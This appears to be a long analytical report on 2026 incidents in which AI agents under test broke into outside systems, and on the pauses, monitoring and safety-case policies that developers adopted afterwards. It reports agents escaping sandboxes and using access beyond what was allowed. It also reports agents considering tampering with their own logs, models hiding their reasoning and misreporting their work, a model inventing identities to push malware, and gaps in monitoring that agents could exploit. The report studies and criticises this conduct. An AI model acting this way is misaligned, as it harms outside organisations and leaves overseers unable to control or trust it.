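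| Anthropic (four incidents) | From April | Cyber tests | Outside organisations' systems | Unauthorised access | First three on 30 July, the earliest after three to four months |
| Google | May | Cyber tests | Three companies' systems | Unauthorised access | 18 September, after about four months |
| OpenAI | 18 June | Training or testing | Australian Medicare statistics portal | Access to non-public files, but no personal data | 24 September, after 98 days |
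| Anthropic | 18 July | Generating example tasks | Philadelphia police website | One false tip, marked as spam | 9 October, after 83 days |
| Meta | By August | Cyber test | One outside company | Unauthorised access | Early August |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Training | An outside chatbot | None reported | Within six days |
| Google model, according to Trajectory Labs | 20 October | Outside firm's experiment | Epoch AI's public website | None reported | By 16 November, within four weeks |

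Victims often did not know that the agents had reached their systems. Two of the first three organisations that Anthropic contacted had not detected its models, according to Fortune (2026). Google confirmed its breaches only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal. Australia's prime minister complained about the delay.

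In the September training run, a monitoring alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop then failed. The run continued for at least two hours until engineers ended it by hand. OpenAI responded by pausing the training of its most capable models.

Trajectory Labs tested what agents do with an impossible task by telling about 40 of them to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. The agents probed the real website of Epoch AI, which owns the mathematics test, for confidential records. Epoch AI then gave them a channel for writing to its staff, and they sent 487 messages in three hours. Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved. Given their instructions, the agents' persistence is hardly a sign of hidden goals, but nobody had told them to attack a website.

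On 23 October, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had, during a test by the UK's AISI, invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even by telling the model that the developers were real. The company said its newer models were less likely to behave this way.

### From 27 incidents to tens of thousands

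By September OpenAI was also disclosing smaller cases. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) mentions six in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. They had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways that OpenAI did not consider breaches. The company told dozens of outside organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. In *What Also Happened*, thezvi accused OpenAI of "slow walking" these disclosures and burying them in Friday afternoon announcements.

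Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The numbers are much lower in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, which alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80.

The figures measure different things. Mills's unnamed sources counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and included tests that deliberately provoked models into misbehaving. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm. Developers run so many tests that even a low rate can produce such a total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not pass any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

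The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that agents have broken into tens of thousands of companies. The 80 incidents were not all successful attacks, and no court has tested California's claim. The gap between 27 and 80 is more informative about oversight than either number, because the public had apparently heard of only about a third of the incidents that OpenAI had identified.

### Two measurements by the UK institute

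Disclosed incidents can't show how often agents misbehave when they have the chance. AISI has measured this in two ways.

In July it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cyber tests with live internet access. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that these occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.5% to 14%. This interval accounts only for chance, and another set of tasks might give a quite different rate.

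AISI later tested models in a simulation, where an attack could not harm anyone. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra launched an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran in the same simulation, so weak security can't explain the difference.

The difference also doesn't prove that Astra was more inclined to break rules, because AISI counted completed attacks and Astra was the more capable model. If both models started an attack in 40% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed about one in six attempts while Astra completed about three in four, the results would be roughly the same two percentages. To separate inclination from ability, AISI would need to compare how often the models started an attack.

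### What switched-off safeguards mean for ordinary use

In AISI's simulation, OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that the companies had also relaxed safeguards in the July breach and Anthropic's first three cases. Relaxing them makes sense when a company wants to measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about its skill. It also means neither 8.2% nor 29.2% is an estimate of how often a customer's agent will break into a computer. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face, but did not test this.

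A public product's safeguards offer little protection during training and testing if the developer switches them off for those stages. Filters also leave the model itself unchanged, so anyone who gets around them or steals the model gets whatever tendencies it has. OpenAI expects open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters, to have comparable abilities soon.

Not every case came from a hacking test. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the police while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and OpenAI's first warning sign came from a spreadsheet.

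### The case for learned misalignment

Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, writing for herself rather than METR. Many AI safety researchers share her concern and attribute the incidents to tendencies the models learned in training.

When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. Unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes this began with training that taught agents to cooperate when they were supposed to, and that the agents then cooperated in other situations too. Such a spread is plausible, since in a 2025 Anthropic experiment a model that learned to cheat also began to sabotage code.

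Learned misalignment best explains why agents continued after writing that Hugging Face was outside their task, and why Mythos 5 was so hard to stop. It also explains why some agents put their own tasks aside to collect access and login details for the group. The misaligned goal of passing a test was modest, but access to other people's computers had become a means to it.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full inquiry should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take months.

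### The case for neglected security

Many security specialists blame the companies. Experts told Axios that the incidents stemmed from preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Researchers interviewed for Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) said companies could do more to contain models whose safeguards they remove.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before July. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. California's attorney general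 called the attack the "predictable result" of the company's culture, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem.

The same outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models reached real systems. It attributed Meta's case to a fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. The Next Web (2026) described "a single point of failure" in how the industry tests its models. That description fits these three cases but not the Hugging Face attack, which started on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

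Neglect explains well why agents got out where and when they did and why developers took so long to notice, but not why an agent with an open connection attacks someone. In about 92% of AISI's runs with live internet access, the agents took no unsanctioned action.

The two explanations can be combined in one equation:

P(incident) = P(opening) × P(misuse given an opening).

Better security makes openings rarer, and better training makes agents less likely to misuse them. Anthropic's first three breaches in 141,000 runs amount to a rate of about 0.002%. If agents misuse an opening 8.2% of the time, as in AISI's test, an opening in about one run in 4,000 would produce that many breaches. This is only an illustration, because AISI may have counted milder actions than Anthropic did. But it shows how rare openings and a moderate tendency to misuse them can together produce breaches, and why eliminating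 either would prevent them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Frenkel and colleagues that the company seemed to have "very bad security, and also sloppy model training practices".

### Between the two camps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, also think each side is partly right. They say OpenAI failed to use known methods of controlling agents that would have prevented the breach. But they reject the view that security for AI agents is a solved problem, because existing methods may not contain more capable agents. They would put additional money into control (restrictions and monitoring outside the model) before alignment (changing the model itself). They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

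This position fits what happened in July well, since a properly monitored sandbox would have contained even badly misaligned agents. The preference for control is harder to justify over the long run, because control depends on monitoring, and agents that tamper with their own records undermine that monitoring. Control is therefore easier when agents are less inclined to tamper.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide release, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. Both admissions matter because their broader view relies on society having time to adapt as a technology spreads, and an agent that escapes from a test reaches outsiders before that period begins.

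They still see support for their belief that dangers will appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The known cases fit this description, but others may have gone undetected. The argument also leaves open how long the gradual phase will last. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He offered this as a possibility, and the July evidence doesn't establish a date.

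### A sceptical reading

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose authors say they have no special expertise in AI, finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, huge computing budgets, a poorly secured sandbox and training that had rewarded cheating. It compares tests under such conditions to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to find out what fails.

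The essay is right that the famous incidents don't show what a customer's agent will do. But its explanation of the attack begins with cheating learned in training, which is what many safety researchers mean by misalignment, so the disagreement is largely about the word. The essay calls the concept incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. The two uses are consistent if misalignment means departing from what the developer intended, since developers intend their models to do neither. The essay is stronger when it asks whose intentions should count, which the UK government also left open in 2023.

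The comparison with aircraft also weakens the sceptics' case in one respect. If a prototype crashed into a stranger's house, people would ask why the manufacturer was flying it there, and the summer's tests likewise put outsiders at risk without their knowledge.

### What the cases mean for the 2023 argument

Developers use sandboxes to try to close an open-ended domain by limiting the consequences of a model's actions. The UK government warned in 2023 that AI systems often use their outputs in ways their designers did not expect, and OpenAI's agents turned a service meant for another purpose into a message board. The incidents strongly support the claim that nobody can list in advance everything a frontier model may do.

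They also support the claim that developers teach models only approximately. OpenAI rewarded cheating for weeks without noticing, and discovered it when reviewing the records after the attack.

The evidence is mixed on whether the dangers lie outside what developers test for. OpenAI was running ExploitGym because it knew its models might be good at hacking, but it had not foreseen hundreds of agents working together on different tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what the agents could do together. The known harm was still small compared with the catastrophes people feared in 2023.

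If the two OpenAI employees' account is accurate, the reply they received is direct evidence that a release schedule outweighed a safety concern. The long delays before disclosure show how little outsiders could see. But Anthropic searched its old test runs on its own initiative, and OpenAI gave outside investigators access to more than a thousand unredacted records. The companies had reasons to act once an incident was public, but this gives weaker protection than a reason to prevent the incident would.

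The 2023 argument was that severe failures may appear first in the world rather than in a test. In the summer of 2026, the tests themselves caused real-world failures. Developers can't respond by testing less, because they would then know less about their models. A government licence required only for release would not have protected Hugging Face either, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

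## 2023 to December 2026: how developers decide whether to go on

A week before the attack on Hugging Face, agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal services, and the company had to decide under pressure whether to continue its cyber tests. Since 2023, developers have tried to make such decisions in advance by writing down which model abilities would require them to add safeguards or stop.

### How a threshold policy works

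Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with similar documents. Under such a policy, a developer names an ability that could do severe harm, such as helping beginners make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become dangerous. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches that level, the developer applies stronger safeguards, or stops developing or releasing the model until it has adequate ones.

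METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what several of these policies share. The policies call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, because a weaker test could miss a danger. Developers typically run the tests during training, before release and after release, and they can revise the policies as they learn more.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds. "High" covers abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" covers abilities that could create new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach High, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

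OpenAI sets a threshold for an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In April 2025 it included three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and AI self-improvement. It left long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) for further research. Several abilities central to active loss of control therefore had no threshold. Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible, because a threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger anything, but it leaves out dangers for which no good test exists.

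A developer could instead set a limit on risk itself, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised the US standards agency NIST against letting such limits decide whether a company releases a model. They also recommended guidance on capability thresholds. A developer can test whether a model finds software flaws but can only guess how likely someone is to use those flaws to cause a disaster.

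In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed that by the next summit, in France in 2025, they would write policies setting limits on the risks from their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own limits.

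### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's reason was that a competitor might not pause.

Whether this is a good reason depends on what a pause does to everyone else. Suppose that three companies each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

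1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9%.

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^2 ≈ 4.0%, so the pause makes the world safer even though nobody else joins it. The pause would fail to reduce the overall risk only if it raised the risk from each remaining company from 2% to about 3%, perhaps because they hired the first company's researchers or won its customers and used the revenue to grow faster. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that "a competitor may not stop" is not enough to justify going on. Anthropic also needs the claim that its absence would make its competitors' work considerably more dangerous.

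Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A promise to stop matters most when a developer would lose ground to competitors by stopping, and under the new condition the promise no longer applies in that situation. Outsiders also can't tell how large a company's lead is while its best models remain unreleased. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for competitors.

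In June Anthropic said that for it to support a pause, several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. He thought the company's head, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

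### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI made the next pauses without waiting for an agreement. In July it suspended internal access to a new model that could pursue an objective for long periods, and later restored some access. OpenAI said that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their sandbox, but that this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

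After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further measures on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it continued smaller-scale training and tests. It restarted that run on 28 August. Some work on Astra, its next model, continued under the new security rules, but many other tasks remained on hold until staff had moved them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

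OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber attack. But most of the agents in the July attack ran on a different model, so better safeguards only for models rated Critical would not have been enough. OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's new monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

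Anthropic also slowed some work that summer. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, a research model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

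In the meantime, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more determined effort might still succeed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

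In response to the September failure, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It has also added a "control room" that it says can stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on the task's own shutdown system. In September, the run continued for at least two hours after the automatic stop failed.

An 11-day pause makes little difference to the pace of AI by itself. If METR's time horizon doubles every 89 days, stopping all progress for 11 days leaves it only about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been:

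1 − 2^(−11/89) ≈ 0.08.

Such a pause is valuable because the developer can use it to fix weaknesses. OpenAI's agents found enough of them during those 11 days to show that the company had needed the time.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put on sale in October. The model was not one of those whose training OpenAI had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). She said it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

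Neither problem involved a dangerous ability crossing a threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its tendencies. If it was no more capable than the version already on sale, a policy based only on abilities would not have stopped it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision to shelve the model part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an assistant that lies about its work, so commercial and safety reasons both favored shelving it. OpenAI also hoped to train the same base model further for later versions, which limited its loss. The shelving is therefore weaker evidence of the company's willingness to give up money for safety than the pauses are, because the pauses delayed research that no customer had complained about.

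### A safety case before training continues

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also proposed a more systematic way to decide when training should continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents, ideally safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. But much of the discussion concerned deployment. Schuett and colleagues wanted a safety case "ahead of deployment", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the term to deployment. OpenAI applied the idea to training after agents had attacked outside companies during tests.

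The technical part of such a case would explain why the training is unlikely to teach misconduct, why the model can't escape containment, and why staff would notice if it tried. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the measures OpenAI recommends. To avoid rewarding cheating, people and AI agents check the training tasks, and the scoring systems penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training must stop.

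Automated scorers should not see a model's chain of thought, even though it could expose cheating. If a scorer penalises a model for writing "I will cheat", the model may learn to leave out the sentence and cheat anyway. Its reasoning would then be less useful to the monitors who read it later.

OpenAI recommends letting partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, so that engineers can find the holes before training continues. Monitoring should have high recall, catching most of the misconduct even if it raises many false alarms. Agents' records should go into storage that nobody can overwrite, since many of the agents in the July attack had considered altering theirs.

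According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the organisational part of OpenAI's proposed principles would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The executives responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If staff failed to acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run would stop automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or score other models, because the misalignment could otherwise spread.

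A veto helps if reviewers judge independently. Suppose that each of three managers would spot an unsafe run half the time. The chance that all three miss it is

0.5^3 = 12.5%.

The same rule also stops more safe runs. If each manager wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, the three stop 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27% of them. A company that values caution should accept this. A larger problem is that the managers are likely to miss the same things, because they work for the same company, face the same deadline and read the same document. In the extreme case where they always agree, the unsafe run goes ahead half the time, as if only one of them had reviewed it.

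OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. An aircraft maker can describe how a wing fails under too much load, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a model will learn from its next month of training. A safety case written at the start would therefore go out of date during the run, which is a good reason to require an updated one each time before training continues. The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, leaving out the use of finished models inside and outside the company.

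In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now used safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. During training, when the company knows least about a model's tendencies, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment as access to the model widens. OpenAI said these requirements slow its releases. The company still judges its own safety cases, though its safety advisers and a board committee may review or oversee the decisions.

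### Amodei's case for a slower frontier

A company that holds back alone still risks losing ground to the others, which was Anthropic's reason for changing its policy in February. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry improve AI more slowly. He wrote that he had changed his mind partly because AI was now helping to build its successors and had been improving much faster since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a swarm with the same tendencies and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe.

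He did not ask companies to stop training. Under "pacing", they would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei set out three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check how models are trained as well as how the finished ones behave.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
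3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. There is a precedent for this step, since banks already have supervisors working among their staff. It also makes the other steps more practical, because a company will not accept a limit on how fast it develops AI if it can't tell whether its competitors are complying.

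Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so studying them for such problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

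This is a persuasive account of what a slowdown is for, but it doesn't fully justify the pace since 2023. Time is useful for building institutions as well as for experimenting on models. Companies could have used those years to write safety cases, secure their test environments and give evaluators access, but they began this work in earnest only after the incidents.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do much less about agents that escape during research.

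Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given it some reason to think so by arguing that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and by supporting restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Some readers suspected that the proposal was marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The company did stand to gain from looking responsible, but giving evaluators access lets outsiders check whether it is.

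In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI development from becoming fully automated. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers.

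Dario Amodei admitted that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into a race to build superhuman AI as well as a race for safety. If Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, competitors who copy them will be poorly protected too. Staying in the lead is worthwhile only if the improvement in safety outweighs the loss of time, and nobody has measured either.

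### Pachocki's proposal to limit log-perplexity

A limit on the speed of AI development requires a way to measure that speed. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen in training.

Suppose that the text contains N tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The log-perplexity is the average

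L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and the perplexity is e^L. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, L is about 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

Pachocki reported log-perplexities on OpenAI's internal codebase. The main text of his essay doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but machine-learning researchers normally use natural logarithms. Assuming he did too, the figures convert as follows.

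| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.48 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A later model | about 0.76 | about 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

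With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have perplexities of about 1.99 and 1.88. The models would rank in the same order.

Pachocki argues that these seemingly small differences have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. OpenAI had given its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up.

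He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that none of them will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also wants developers to work out together how to test such models and to have others challenge their safety cases by the time they first use them.

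Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will appear near 0.68 to 0.70, and that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. Tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, a problem that developers faced in 2023 and have not solved in three years of progress. Pachocki also expects models to recognise tests more often and existing methods of checking alignment to work less well, which would make the problem harder.

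His proposal still improves on threshold policies in one respect, because a perplexity limit applies even if nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. A threshold policy takes effect only after someone names a dangerous ability and finds it in a model. But perplexity doesn't measure danger, so developers might stop well before a model becomes dangerous or well after. No theory connects 0.70 with any particular ability, and Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which levels would bring which skills.

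### Objections to a perplexity limit

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120. If one company's tokeniser splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 160, the models' log-perplexities are

120/120 = 1.00 and 120/160 = 0.75.

A model that uses more tokens per word can look far more advanced than another model without being any better. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by the number of words or characters removes this difference.

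The test material is a harder problem. Nobody outside OpenAI can check figures measured on its private code, and a model trained on more code will do better on code than one trained on more novels. A common test would need text that every company agreed was representative and that none had used in training. Once published, that text could easily end up in the next model's training data.

OpenAI's own curve may be unreliable too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

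The more serious objection is that perplexity measures pretraining and misses much of what happens afterwards. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from teaching models to reason and from other training after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 never to go below GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, which is one reason he wants other measures alongside perplexity.

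In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman added that a company could easily and deliberately worsen its model's perplexity while hardly reducing the model's useful abilities. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be even easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman also objected that companies would keep discovering better methods while respecting the limit, so progress could jump once the limit ended or someone stole the methods. He preferred limits on computing power. But a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered perplexity a better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

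Pachocki himself also raised the difficulty that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. It can't reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60 (an invented figure), the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error (0.08 out of 0.39), while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half (0.08 out of 0.16). Equal falls may therefore bring increasingly large gains in ability, so a limit that looks slightly too loose could be much too loose.

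Given these objections, perplexity cannot be the only limit. It is still useful as an early warning within a single company, which can keep the tokeniser and test data the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would publish their own perplexity figures.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They argued that even a well-aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common rules, much as Anthropic had cited competitors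 in February as a reason not to pause alone. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Anthropic, meanwhile, said it had delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Her sources described internal models as difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

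The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but also better at earning rewards by getting around safeguards. Second, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it, which would undermine the monitoring that OpenAI's new safeguards partly depend on. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and others feared executives would put profits first.

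Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. That is a large number for a news report, and it makes it unlikely that the account was invented or reflects a single grievance. But readers can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models or what share of the staff agreed with them. Worried employees may also be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article includes no test results showing how often the models hid their reasoning. It is good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but weaker evidence about the models.

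OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

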